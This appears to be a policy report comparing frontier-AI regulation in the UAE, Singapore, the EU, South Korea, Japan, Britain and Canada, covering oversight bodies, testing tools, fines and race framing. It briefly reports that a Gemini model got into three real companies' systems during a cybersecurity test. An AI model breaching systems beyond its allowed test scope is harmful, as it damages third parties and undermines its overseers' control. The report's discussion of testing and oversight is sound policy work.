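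A governance board oversees all this. According to Aletihad, an Emirati newspaper, its members are G42's chief responsible AI officer, head of technology risk, general counsel and head of responsible AI. All four work for G42, whose launches they might have to delay. G42 also promises internal audits, annual external reviews and a public transparency report.

An external reviewer could embarrass G42 but could not fine it or stop a release. No Emirati law requires the company to have, follow or keep the framework. Most other developers' policies also began without legal force, but the EU and South Korea have since turned some of the promises into legal duties. The framework also covers only G42, so it places no limits on the Falcon models.

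### Fast decisions with few outside checks

The UAE's system has advantages in speed and enforcement. G42 completed the first buildings on the campus about 19 months after the announcement, despite a war. The British government went longer than that without publishing its planned AI bill. If the UAE's leaders wanted a frontier safety law, they could probably have one within months, and the state's influence over the main developer would make it easier to enforce.

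The same concentration of power makes it less likely that anyone will ask for such a law. Sheikh Tahnoun controls G42, advises on national security and also chairs Abu Dhabi's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, according to the Department of Government Enablement – Abu Dhabi. The law firm White & Case describes the council's job as regulating AI projects, investment and research in the emirate. South Korea's science ministry also funds and regulates AI developers, but its minister does not control one. An official who thought a G42 model was too dangerous to release would have to take the matter to a council whose chairman controls the company.

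The Emirati public also has few ways to object. The Federal National Council is mainly advisory, and the emirates' rulers appoint half its members. In Britain, by contrast, MPs questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in an open hearing in October 2026. The UAE also has no free press to publish what officials would prefer to hide. The redesign of the 5 GW campus became known because six people spoke anonymously to foreign reporters.

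Surveillance is a worry. In 2019 Reuters reported that former American intelligence officers had helped the UAE hack the phones of activists and journalists. Later that year The New York Times reported that American officials believed ToTok, a popular Emirati messaging app, was a spying tool, which its founders denied. Reporters also found links between the app and G42. These cases are several years old and do not show how the government uses AI now, but it has since gained much better tools. Abu Dhabi's agreement with Microsoft and Core42 is for a single government cloud that can process more than 11 million digital interactions a day. The cloud should speed up public services, but it could also make it easier for the state to track what a person does across them.

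American customer checks offer little protection against surveillance by the UAE government, because that government is an approved buyer of the chips. The December decree-law might help a resident who is refused a permit, since the ministry must disclose if AI played a substantive part in the decision and the resident can challenge it, but a dissident who never learns that an agency is using AI to watch him has no decision to challenge.

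## Singapore: voluntary frameworks, testing tools and narrow binding laws

Singapore has published AI guidelines since 2019 and built tools for testing AI systems, but almost all of this guidance is voluntary. Its binding rules cover particular harms, such as deepfakes of election candidates, or particular industries, such as banking. As in the UAE, no law requires developers to test frontier models or report what those models can do. Singapore has done more than the UAE to spell out good practice for companies, and has brought American and Chinese researchers together to agree on priorities for safety research.

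### Why a small trading state prefers guidance

Singapore has about six million people, and its trade is worth roughly three times its GDP. A foreign developer could leave such a small market without losing much revenue. Singaporean AI companies need customers abroad, so they benefit more from a test those customers recognise than from a licence valid only in Singapore.

The government mainly wants growth. Its second national AI strategy, published in December 2023, aimed to triple the number of AI practitioners to 15,000. A few months later ministers promised more than S$1 billion (about US$780 million) over five years for computing power, talent and industry. Officials treat safety as a way to build the trust needed for adoption. A press release from the digital ministry (MDDI), *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes a "practical and balanced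 approach" that combines safeguards with room to innovate.

Singapore also has a technical reason for caution about legislating. AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) acknowledges that the usual evaluations of generative AI fall far short of a robust safety assessment. The foundation is a non-profit subsidiary of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates media and telecoms and also promotes the digital industry. If tests are still this poor, a law that prescribes one could soon be out of date. But poor tests don't explain why developers have no duty to report serious accidents, since reporting requires no new science.

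Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 is not specific to AI, but it makes AI developers' work easier. It lets companies copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them by computer, even for profit, and lawyers generally think this covers training AI models. In Britain, by contrast, the AI minister has cited copyright law as a barrier to training frontier models.

### From automated decisions to AI agents

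Singapore published its first Model AI Governance Framework in 2019 and a second edition in 2020. It recommends that organisations using AI to make or support decisions, such as banks and insurers, be able to explain those decisions, treat people fairly, assign responsibility for AI internally and tell customers how they use it. They should also decide how closely to involve humans, based on how likely a mistake is and how much harm it could do. For example, a hospital should have a doctor check a diagnosis made by AI, but a shop can let software recommend shoes without human review.

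The 2024 framework extended this advice to generative AI and to the companies that develop the models. It assigns responsibility according to how much control each party has. For example, a hospital that builds an assistant on a closed model cannot inspect the model's training, so the developer should take responsibility for the training. The framework recommends that developers publish something like a food label, covering the types of training data, test results, safety measures, known risks and intended uses. It also recommends that developers give outside researchers a way to report flaws, and that companies have third parties test their systems.

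The framework comes closest to frontier regulation in a short passage on disclosure. It calls for more transparency to government about advanced models that could affect national security and suggests that policymakers could set risk thresholds above which "additional oversight measures would apply". Singapore has not put such a threshold into law.

The government launched its third framework, for AI agents, on 22 January 2026, the day South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a version revised after feedback from more than 60 companies, is aimed at organisations that deploy agents. They should:

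- assess the risks first and limit what the agent can access and do;
- make named people responsible for it and require human approval at important points;
- test the agent before launch, introduce it gradually and monitor it;
- tell users what it can do and train them to supervise it.

In one case study, the automation company Dayos rated each type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether it could be reversed and whether a human could realistically check it. An agent now handles the safest 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, though a reviewer audits a sample. For another 30%, the agent suggests a fix for an engineer to approve or reject. It doesn't handle the riskiest 10%, which include security changes.

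IMDA is more careful about human oversight than South Korea's science ministry, which excludes a system from its high-impact category if a human intervenes in the final decision. IMDA warns that people come to trust a reliable system too much. It suggests monitoring how often reviewers overrule an AI agent and how quickly they respond, since someone who approves 500 requests in an hour is probably not reading them. But IMDA's checks are voluntary, while South Korea's rule is part of a binding law.

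Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their AI agents do. If an agent leaks customer records, for example, the data protection law applies, with a maximum fine of S$1 million or 10% of turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher.

### How AI Verify assesses a system

IMDA released AI Verify as open-source software in 2023. It combines technical tests with questions about how a company manages its AI, and covers eleven principles, including safety, fairness and human oversight. Digital Watch's *Singapore opens global sandbox to test AI responsibly* reports that these principles correspond to American and international frameworks and to the Hiroshima code of conduct. This should let a company use much of the same evidence in several countries.

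The original toolkit has technical tests for only three principles: fairness, explainability and robustness. For example, a bank could check a model that screens loan applications by running the toolkit on its own computers, using past applications whose outcomes it knows. The fairness test compares the model's error rates across groups. If the model wrongly rejects 8% of creditworthy men and 15% of creditworthy women, the gap is seven percentage points.

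The explainability test estimates how much each piece of information, such as income, affected the result. The robustness test adds errors to the data and measures how much less accurate the model becomes. For the other principles, staff answer questions and provide documents, such as a record of who can overrule the model.

AI Verify then produces a report but sets no pass mark. The bank decides whether a seven-point gap is acceptable and doesn't have to show anyone the result.

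Chatbots need different tests because they can give an almost unlimited range of answers. In 2024 the foundation released Moonshot, a tool that runs standard sets of questions on language models and helps testers try to provoke unwanted output. IMDA then drafted a voluntary starter kit for testing the applications that companies build on these models. According to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, the draft covered four risks: hallucination (false output that sounds plausible), undesirable content, data leaks and attacks on the application. These risks matter to a bank or hospital, but they don't include the possibility that the underlying model could help someone make a biological weapon.

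### What the assurance pilot found

In February 2025 IMDA and the foundation began a pilot to find out how outside testing works in practice. They paired 17 organisations deploying generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. About half the participants were based in Singapore and the rest in eight other places, including Britain, France and the United States.

The applications had to be in use or about to launch, and the tester could not be the company that built or deployed them. The testers examined whole applications as well as the models inside them. A model might summarise text well in a laboratory but fail in a hospital because the software gives it the wrong patient's file. One pair tested a tool that summarises medical reports, and another tested an assistant for detecting money laundering.

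AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that participants found it difficult to decide what to test. Off-the-shelf test questions seldom matched the job an application had to do, so participants rarely used them except to check the content of public-facing applications. Most wrote their own. They mainly used human reviewers or another language model to grade the answers. Using a model is cheaper at scale, but the model can make mistakes, so the foundation recommends checking its judgements against those of human experts.

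The pilot was more useful for learning how to test AI than for finding out how safe companies' AI is. Participation was voluntary, and companies that expect embarrassing results are less likely to volunteer. Most of the workflows also involved a human, so the findings may not apply to agents that act alone.

The pilot led to a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* reports that it had supported tests of 30 applications. EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) reports that the government announced a scheme in May 2026 to accredit testing firms, due to launch by the third quarter.

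Accreditation could give voluntary testing more force. Japan's soft law relies heavily on companies' respect for official guidance, whereas Singapore is trying to create a market in which customers ask for proof of testing. If a hospital refuses to buy software without a report from an accredited tester, the supplier has to get one, even though no law requires it. But customers have little reason to pay for tests of dangers to other people, such as cyberattacks.

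### Laws against particular harms

Singapore can be strict when it legislates. In October 2024 Parliament banned online election advertising that uses digitally generated or altered content to realistically show a candidate saying or doing something they did not. The ban runs from the day the government issues the writ for an election until the polls close, a period of less than three weeks in 2025. It applies whether the content favours or harms the candidate, and whether it was made with AI or older editing methods.

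The official in charge of the election can order people to take the material down and platforms to block it. A social media company that disobeys faces a fine of up to S$1 million, nearly forty times the maximum fine under South Korea's AI Basic Act. Anyone else who disobeys faces a fine of up to S$1,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

Other laws cover online harm all year round. Since 2023 IMDA has been able to order social media services to block seriously harmful content, such as material that promotes suicide or terrorism, for users in Singapore. The maximum fine for refusing is also S$1 million. In November 2025 Parliament passed a law to create an Online Safety Commission to help victims of harms such as harassment and intimate image abuse. The commission can order a person or platform to remove material. An individual who disobeys faces a fine of up to S$20,000 or up to a year in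 prison, and a company faces a fine of up to S$500,000. The law also covers abusive deepfakes, though the government planned to start with other harms.

Singapore's financial regulator has strong powers to back its guidance. The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines in November 2025 that would have every financial institution list its AI systems, assess how much harm each could do and make its board responsible for the risks. Breaking a guideline isn't an offence, but the authority takes it into account when it judges how well a firm manages risk. Its binding rules on technology carry fines of up to S$1 million per breach. It can also restrict a bank's business, as it did after repeated outages at DBS, the country's largest bank, when it barred the bank from buying new businesses or making non-essential IT changes for six months from November 2023.

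### Why deepfakes got a law and frontier models did not

An election deepfake has an identifiable victim, and Singapore's officials can deal with it by having a platform block it in the country. This is a small burden on the platform and delays no product. If a developer in California trains a dangerous model, Singapore would need access to the model, people who can test it and enough influence to make the developer change it, because blocking a web page would not solve the problem.

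Existing institutions also matter, because the election official, media regulator and financial authority already had legal powers that Parliament could extend to new technology. Singapore's AI Safety Institute, based at Nanyang Technological University, is a research body without such powers.

Politics may also play a part. The governing party has long taken a firm line on online speech, and critics fear that officials will use such laws against opponents. The election deepfake law is easier to defend because it protects candidates from every party. But it still regulates online speech, where the state was used to giving orders, and the state has no comparable tradition for AI models.

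These reasons explain the difference better than they justify it. Singapore already supervises foreign banks, which accept strict rules because the city is an important financial centre. Its lesser power over AI developers is a weak reason not to make them report serious incidents, since reporting would be a small burden.

### The Singapore Consensus

On 26 April 2025 Singapore hosted more than 100 people from 11 countries to agree on priorities for technical safety research. The planning committee included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind contributed alongside researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Shanghai AI Laboratory. All took part as individuals, so the agreed priorities did not bind their employers or governments.

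*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) divides AI safety research into risk assessment, development and control. Risk assessment means measuring what a system can do and how much harm it could cause. Development covers specifying how a system should behave, building it that way and checking the result. Control covers monitoring a system after release and intervening when something goes wrong.

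The document also argues for cooperation between rivals. Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but share safety information, because a crash can make people afraid to fly on any plane. Song and colleagues think AI developers could similarly share ways to evaluate risks or verify claims without giving away much of their advantage. The argument is persuasive for sharing a method of detecting failures, but less so for sharing a detailed test of cyberattack skills, which could also help a rival improve those skills.

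The participants left AI policy out of scope. That probably made it easier to agree, since they did not have to settle who should enforce safety rules or whether the United States should restrict chip exports to China.

A second meeting in May 2026 drew participants from 13 countries. Contributors included staff from Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance, whereas most Chinese contributors in 2025 came from universities and research institutes. The resulting report, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), adds a fourth research area on helping society withstand failures and misuse that are not prevented. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, including giving them as little access as possible and making sure people can interrupt them.

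The new report, which IMDA officials helped to coordinate, also weakens the case for relying on guidance. Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that "developing better methods alone is not enough without stronger incentives and accountability mechanisms". They do not call for a Singaporean law, but their conclusions are hard to reconcile with the idea that governments should mostly wait for the science to improve.

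After the first meeting, the safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea, both members of the international network of such bodies, tested AI agents on 12 realistic tasks. Singapore AISI reports that agents could finish a task correctly and still mishandle sensitive data. The Consensus recommends this kind of research, but it may not have prompted these tests, since Singapore was already running joint tests before 2025.

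### Can Singapore broker between the United States and China?

Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that countries such as Singapore can gain influence from the rivalry between the United States and China. Advanced AI models are so complex that even their developers cannot fully explain them, and companies and governments have reasons to keep the details secret, so outsiders have to rely on audits, certificates and disclosure. If the United States and China cannot trust each other's claims, a third country with respected institutions could check those claims or help make the two countries' rules compatible.

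Tran calls countries like Singapore "technological swing states" and describes its strategy as selective alignment, which means working with the United States, China and the EU on particular issues without siding with any of them on every issue. Singapore's data centres and undersea cables make it hard for neighbours to bypass, and it can pass ideas between Southeast Asia and the rest of the world. Singapore chairs the AI governance working group of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian regional bloc, which has turned international principles into a regional guide, as IMDA officials describe in *Strengthening global AI Safety*.

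AI Singapore, a national research programme, has also built versions of its SEA-LION language models on open-weight models from Google, a US company, and from Alibaba, a Chinese one.

Tran compares only South Korea, Singapore and India, and describes the study as an initial exploration that does not offer a full causal theory. The study shows that Singapore is well placed to mediate between the United States and China, but not that it has changed what either country does. Tran gives no example of stronger evidence, such as an agreement that the two countries reached through Singapore or a Singaporean certificate that both accepted for a frontier model.

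The Consensus is good evidence that Singapore can bring US and Chinese scientists and companies together, but much weaker evidence that it can do the same for their governments. The 2026 contributors included staff from a research academy under China's industry ministry, but none listed a US federal body as an affiliation.

Singapore also has limited room to stay neutral. In early 2025 prosecutors charged three men with fraud over servers that ministers said might contain Nvidia chips subject to American export controls. The government said it had no legal duty to enforce other countries' unilateral controls but would not let companies evade them by deception. The United States made no exception for Singapore when it barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 in June 2026.

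The lack of binding rules weakens the certification part of Tran's argument. Singapore has useful experience testing chatbots and business tools, but it has no right to examine the frontier models that the two powers worry about most. But Chinese and American companies may find it easier to meet in a country that isn't trying to regulate them. That advantage is probably modest, because companies came to both meetings even though staff from the EU's AI Office attended.

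Technical standards seem more promising than certifying frontier models. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* describes a proposed international standard for testing generative AI, based partly on AI Verify and the starter kit. If Chinese and American members accept it, developers in both countries could test their models in the same way and compare the results. Other governments could then make the standard compulsory, though it would remain voluntary in Singapore.

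## What each country could require of one frontier developer

This section applies the seven countries' laws, as they stood in early December 2026, to an imaginary American developer with annual revenue of $10 billion. The developer has trained a new general-purpose model using 3 × 10^26 FLOP. It keeps the weights private and sells access to the model in all seven countries from its offices in California.

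The model is well above both compute thresholds:

3 × 10^26 ÷ 10^25 = 30 times the EU's threshold

3 × 10^26 ÷ 10^26 = 3 times South Korea's threshold

In the EU, the developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it will pass the threshold. A company that has reserved enough chips for a training run this large knows that from the beginning, so its notice would probably be due around the time training starts. In South Korea, compute is one of three criteria, and the other two require judgement. The table assumes that the science ministry decides the model meets all three.

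### Legal demands in December 2026

The table covers duties concerning the model's safety. It leaves out laws on data protection, copyright and online content, which several of these governments could also use against the developer. "No" means officials can ask, but the developer can lawfully refuse.

| Country | Notice to the state | Risk plan | Testing before release | Incident reports | Inspection | Withdrawal | Maximum fine |
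|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France (through the EU) | Yes, within two weeks | Yes | Yes, by the developer; the Commission can also demand access | Yes | Yes | Yes | $300 million |
| South Korea | Safety results, but no notice of training | Yes | The developer assesses its own model | Detailed rules in draft | Yes, but mostly suspended | Yes, through a suspension order | About $20,000 |
| Japan | No | No | No | No | No | No | None |
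| United Kingdom | No | No | No | No | No | No | None |
| Canada | No | No | No | No | No | No | None |
| United Arab Emirates | No | No | No | No | No | No | None |
| Singapore | No | No | No | No | No | No | None |

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), EU officials inspecting a model can ask for its source code, its weights and access to the computers that run it, with up to the same access as the developer's own employees. They can also make the developer turn off its logging so that the developer cannot watch what the evaluators do.

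Three of the "None" entries could change soon. Japan's draft penalties would reach about $628,000. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill sets a maximum penalty of 4% of turnover. If ministers applied that maximum to this developer, it would be $400 million, more than the EU could fine it. Canada's chatbot bill would allow penalties of $300 million for a violation and $500 million for disobeying an order, but only for breaches of its chatbot rules.

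### Why the EU's fine is 15,000 times South Korea's

For this developer, the EU's limit is 3% of worldwide turnover. The Korean limit is a fixed 30 million won, converted here at the International Trade Administration's rate of $662 million for a trillion won:

EU: 0.03 × $10 billion = $300 million

South Korea: 30 million won ≈ $19,900

Ratio: $300 million ÷ $19,900 ≈ 15,000

The developer earns $300 million in about 11 days and $19,900 in about a minute.

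Neither fine can arrive quickly. The EU's procedure usually runs as follows:

1. The Commission asks for information. It can also evaluate the model or request changes to it.
2. It opens formal proceedings.
3. It sends the developer its preliminary findings and, on request, lets it see the documents behind them.
4. The developer has at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages.
5. The Commission decides whether the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently. It then sets the fine according to the nature, gravity and duration of the breach.
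6. If the developer goes to the EU's Court of Justice, the court can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each formal request restarts that period, but the total normally cannot exceed ten years.

The EU could also fine the developer for refusing to provide information or access. The current text in the European Commission's *Article 101* limits these fines to 3% of turnover, the same as for other breaches, so the developer would risk a fine of up to $300 million. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower limit of 1%, which would be $100 million.

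South Korea's process has fewer steps, but it gives the developer an extra chance to avoid a fine. According to Shin & Kim, the minister can open an investigation after learning of a suspected breach or receiving a complaint. The ministry then orders the developer to fix the problem, and can fine it for the safety breach only if it disobeys. A developer that ignored its safety duties for a year and then obeyed the first order would not be fined for the breach. The ministry isn't opening routine investigations until at least January 2027.

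The ministry could fine the company more directly for failing to appoint a Korean representative. The company needs a representative because it has no office in Korea and its revenue is about 15 times the threshold of 1 trillion won.

The developer would probably worry more about losing the EU or South Korean market than about the fine in either place. If it earned 20% of its revenue in the EU and 2% in South Korea, a ban would cost it as much as the maximum fine after 55 days in the EU and after less than an hour in South Korea.

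The Commission could also ban a model before it fines the developer. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if the developer appears to have broken the Act and there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests.

### If the developer releases the weights

If the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, its main safety duties in the EU stay the same, because the exemptions for open models don't apply to models with systemic risk. But the Commission's power to withdraw the model becomes much weaker, because thousands of people might already have copies by the time it could make the company take the files off its website. To keep the model out of circulation, officials would have to act before publication, with whatever evidence they had by then.

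Open weights also raise the question of who is responsible for modified versions. Under the EU's one-third rule, a start-up that fine-tunes this model would normally become the provider of the modified version only if the fine-tuning used more than 10^26 FLOP, which is far more compute than most start-ups could afford.

South Korea's draft rules would be harsher on the start-up. Because they add the compute used for fine-tuning to the compute already used, the start-up's version would begin at 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Even fine-tuning that used fairly little compute could make the start-up responsible for the whole model, if officials thought the change was substantial and the version met the other two criteria. This makes BSA's objection to the draft more serious for open models than for closed ones.

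An open release would help countries that have no legal right of access. The British, Japanese, Canadian and Singaporean institutes could download the model and test it without the developer's permission, provided they had enough computing power. But they could not start testing until the model was released, when criminals could also start using it.

### If the ability comes from computation in use

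A developer can also make a model more capable by letting it do more computation each time it answers. The model might work through a long chain of reasoning, or try a problem many times and choose the best attempt. Suppose the company keeps its weights closed and reaches the same ability this way, with only 5 × 10^25 FLOP of training. That is still five times the EU's threshold, but only half of South Korea's.

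The Korean safety duties would no longer apply, even if the model were just as dangerous, because they cover only systems that meet all three criteria. If the company needed only 8 × 10^24 FLOP for training, the model would fall below the EU's threshold too. The extra computation used to answer questions can be enormous, but it doesn't count as training. If a hard question takes 10^17 operations, a billion such questions take 10^26, as much as the Korean threshold.

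The European Commission could still designate the smaller model as a systemic risk, but the developer would no longer have to report itself for passing the threshold. Until the Commission designated the model, the developer would not have to look for dangerous abilities or report serious incidents. The Commission has a panel of 60 independent experts, which can alert it to systemic risks, and an online tool for whistleblowers.

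Nothing would change in the other five countries, because they have no compute threshold. Britain's institute tests what models can do, so it could examine the smaller model in the same way if the developer agreed.

### The weaknesses of compute thresholds

Training compute is an imperfect measure of danger because it doesn't directly measure what a model can do. It becomes less reliable as training methods improve. If, for illustration, the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a developer could match the original 3 × 10^26 model without passing South Korea's threshold after about 19 months, and without passing the EU's after just under five years. Lowering the thresholds would help, but it would also cover more models that pose no danger.

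Training compute is also hard to check from outside. Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP while its chips run at 40% of their peak speed. An official who knows every input to the calculation except that percentage might guess 25% and get 9.4 × 10^25, below the Korean threshold, or guess 50% and get 1.9 × 10^26, nearly twice the threshold.

ITIF calls South Korea's use of compute thresholds "blunt" and wants oversight based on how systems perform. It worries mainly about needless burdens on companies. But the Korean rules are more likely to miss a dangerous model below the threshold than to burden a harmless one above it, because the other two criteria can only remove models from coverage.

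Using compute at an early stage still makes sense because a developer can predict how much it will use before it trains the model. Tests of ability have to wait until there is a model to test, and even then they can miss things. A compute threshold is therefore a reasonable way to decide which developers must come forward first. It should not be the only way a developer can fall under the law, and on this point the EU's law is better designed than South Korea's.

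To close the gap, Kim Sung-won and other Korean lawmakers introduced a bill on 3 August that would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). Letting officials designate a model regardless of its training compute would be an improvement.

### Four rankings of the seven countries

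There is no single answer to which country is strictest with this developer. The order depends on what one measures:

- **Duties on paper:** France, South Korea, Japan, then the other four tied.
- **Power to compel:** France, South Korea, then the other five tied.
- **Technical ability to check:** the United Kingdom, France, then Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada roughly level, with the UAE last.
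- **Enforcement so far:** France, Japan, South Korea, then the other four tied.

Most of France's high rankings are due to the EU. Japan ranks third for duties because its Act tells companies to cooperate with the government, though it cannot force them to. These two rankings count only AI laws that apply to the developer of a frontier model, so they exclude Singapore's powers over banks and election deepfakes.

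Legal doubts about incidents during testing make the EU's power less certain. Google is affected as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. It said in September that a Gemini model had got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

Britain leads on technical ability because its institute has more than 100 technical specialists and regular practice with the newest models. The Commission's team is much smaller. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports 36 people in its evaluation unit, while *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026) describes a new team of 38. Christoph cites a recommendation to expand the staff supervising general-purpose models to at least 160 by 2030. The middle of this ranking is the least reliable because the four institutes there publish too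 little about their work on frontier models to distinguish them. The UAE is last because its best-known safety framework belongs to a company, G42, rather than a public testing body.

Japan ranks above South Korea on enforcement, even though its AI law has no penalties, because its government has made inquiries under that law, though some companies refused to cooperate. South Korea has a stronger law, but its ministry has spent the first year mostly giving advice. British Columbia's order to OpenAI doesn't count here because it came from a privacy commissioner.

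Even the EU was still only requesting information from companies in November. Its first requests went to more than 30 companies, and The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes them as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation.

Enforcement might follow the pattern of the EU's law on large online platforms. Christoph notes that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's main duties taking effect, but that none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. At that pace, the imaginary developer would probably not be fined before August 2027.

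## Whether the idea of an AI race weakened safety rules

Several of the seven governments have warned about falling behind in AI, and most of them require little of frontier developers. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*, a campaign group's report on AI in public services, describes regulators' attitudes as apparently shifting "under pressure by the AI race". But the warnings may not have caused the weak rules, because a government can have other reasons for light rules and mention the race only because it is more persuasive.

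### What would count as evidence

To blame race framing for a weak rule, one would want to find four things:

- officials changed or dropped a specific provision between drafts;
- they gave competition with other countries as a reason;
- they used that argument before they made the change;
- no other explanation fits the facts as well.

Race framing is narrower than a general dislike of red tape. A ministry uses it when it drops a reporting duty because the paperwork would let American or Chinese companies pull ahead of its own. If the ministry drops the duty because start-ups can't afford lawyers, it is making an ordinary argument about costs.

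The test works best where governments publish their drafts. In the UAE, nobody outside the government would know if officials had drafted a frontier AI law and then abandoned it.

| Country | What happened to the rules | Did race framing weaken them? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | The ministry narrowed the Act's duties and suspended most enforcement | Probably, in how officials apply the Act | Medium |
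| Japan | The 2025 Act left out penalties that a party group had proposed in 2024 | Probably | Medium |
| United Kingdom | Ministers never published the frontier AI bill they had promised | A little, but other causes mattered more | Medium |
| France (through the EU) | The EU postponed its high-risk rules and kept its frontier duties | Partly for the delay, but not for the frontier duties | Medium |
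| Canada | The bill lapsed and the next government did not revive it | Not for the failure, but probably for the decision not to revive it | High for the first, medium for the second |
| United Arab Emirates | No draft is public | Impossible to tell | Low |
| Singapore | The government chose guidance from the start | Probably not | Low |

Japan comes closest to showing that the idea of an AI race weakened safety rules. A 2024 outline of its AI law included penalties, but the Act that passed did not, and officials justified the Act partly by comparing Japan's AI investment with other countries'. According to Dogan Kosterit (2025), in *Japan's AI Promotion Act*, Japan leaned towards strong regulation while the United States and the EU did, then changed its mind as major countries began to see strict rules as a barrier to innovation. Dogan Kosterit also reports that some experts think the government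 deliberately left out enforcement to avoid discouraging investment. The main weakness in this evidence is that the outline came from a working group in the ruling party, so the government did not remove the penalties from its own bill.

South Korea's change is easier to document, but the reason for it is less clear. The science ministry cited international trends when it put promotion ahead of regulation, and two months later it widened the grace period to cover investigations. But companies also lacked clear guidelines, so the ministry might have given them a year to prepare even if it had no interest in the race. The deputy prime minister's argument that a country still catching up should not slow itself down is a clear example of race framing. He made it eight months after the grace period began, so it cannot explain the original decision, though it might help explain an extension in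 2027.

In the EU, Macron promised to simplify the rules so that Europe could keep pace, and France later joined Germany in asking for a delay. The technical standards were also late, which would have justified some delay even without the race argument. The duties for frontier developers remained in place after both the 2023 dispute over foundation models and the 2026 amendments.

Singapore published its first AI framework in 2019, before ChatGPT and most of today's talk of an AI race, so the idea of a race is less likely to have weakened safety rules there.

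### Pressure from Washington

American pressure explains more of the delay to Britain's AI bill than the idea of a race does. In February 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* still expected a narrow frontier AI bill "in the coming weeks". Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* reported that ministers had put it off until the summer to align with the new US administration, and had repeatedly delayed it for fear of a backlash from Washington. The bill would have made companies give their models to the AI Security Institute for testing.

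Fear of Washington's reaction is a different motive from fear that British companies will lose the AI race to foreign ones. A minister worried about Washington would fear tariffs or a diplomatic row even if Britain had no AI companies.

In June 2025, President Trump broke off trade talks over Canada's tax on large digital companies, and Canada dropped it within days. The evidence that American pressure influenced Britain's AI bill is weaker, because reporters described ministers' fears rather than a specific American threat.

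The Trump administration also cannot have been the main cause of several other decisions, because they came before Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025. By then, South Korea's Assembly had passed its Act, Canada's bill had lapsed and Japan's expert group had recommended a lighter law. American pressure could have influenced what these governments did afterwards. When the Korean ministry cited "international trends" in November 2025, it may have been thinking partly of Washington.

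Dependence on access to American models overlaps with American pressure, since the US government can cut off a model as easily as its developer can. This dependence plausibly helps explain British caution, but it cannot fully explain weak laws. South Korea also relies on American frontier models and has a much smaller market than the EU, yet it passed a binding law. The British government was also most explicit about the risk of losing access in December 2026, nearly two years after it began postponing the bill.

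### Lobbying, legal habits and low adoption

Company lobbying is hard to separate from race framing because companies often invoke the race when they lobby. According to *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025), more than 160 executives from companies such as Siemens, Renault and Airbus warned in a letter that the EU AI Act could drive investors away and leave Europe less productive than the United States. Meta later drafted a letter that more than 50 companies signed, according to the think tank CEPA. The signatories warned that Europe "risks falling further behind in the AI era".

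The letters do not show that the companies got their way. The executives who asked for a two-year pause in 2025 got a delay of 12 to 16 months for the high-risk rules and none for the general-purpose rules. Developers also don't all want the same thing. In GZERO Media's *Meta and Co. ask EU to sync on AI laws*, Scott Wallsten, president of the Technology Policy Institute, notes that Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed the second letter, and Anthropic asked Japan for binding rules.

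Legal tradition explains a country's initial choice of soft law better than it explains why the country later changes its approach. Japanese companies kept the same habit of following official guidance while politicians proposed penalties, dropped them and then returned to them, so something other than legal tradition must have changed.

Low AI adoption worried Japan and Canada. It is a good reason to pay for training and computing power, but a weaker one for sparing frontier developers from safety tests, because those tests apply to a handful of companies, not to every factory or shop that might use AI. Its larger effect was probably to make the race argument believable. Ministers who saw their country near the bottom of an international ranking were more likely to accept that any new rule was nonessential.

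Poor parliamentary management explains why Canada's bill failed, but it explains little about the other countries. South Korea and Japan passed their laws without great difficulty, and the British government never introduced a frontier AI bill in Parliament.

### How often companies delay their models

Fear of losing access would be reasonable if companies often withheld models because of regulation. The most useful data come from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers counted the releases that reached the EU or the UK later than the United States, or never reached them, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason in each case.

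Companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU (about 41) and 7% in the UK (about 26). The researchers looked for the causes of 68 cases, so they seem to have counted a model twice if it came late to both places. They tentatively attributed 56 cases mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product.

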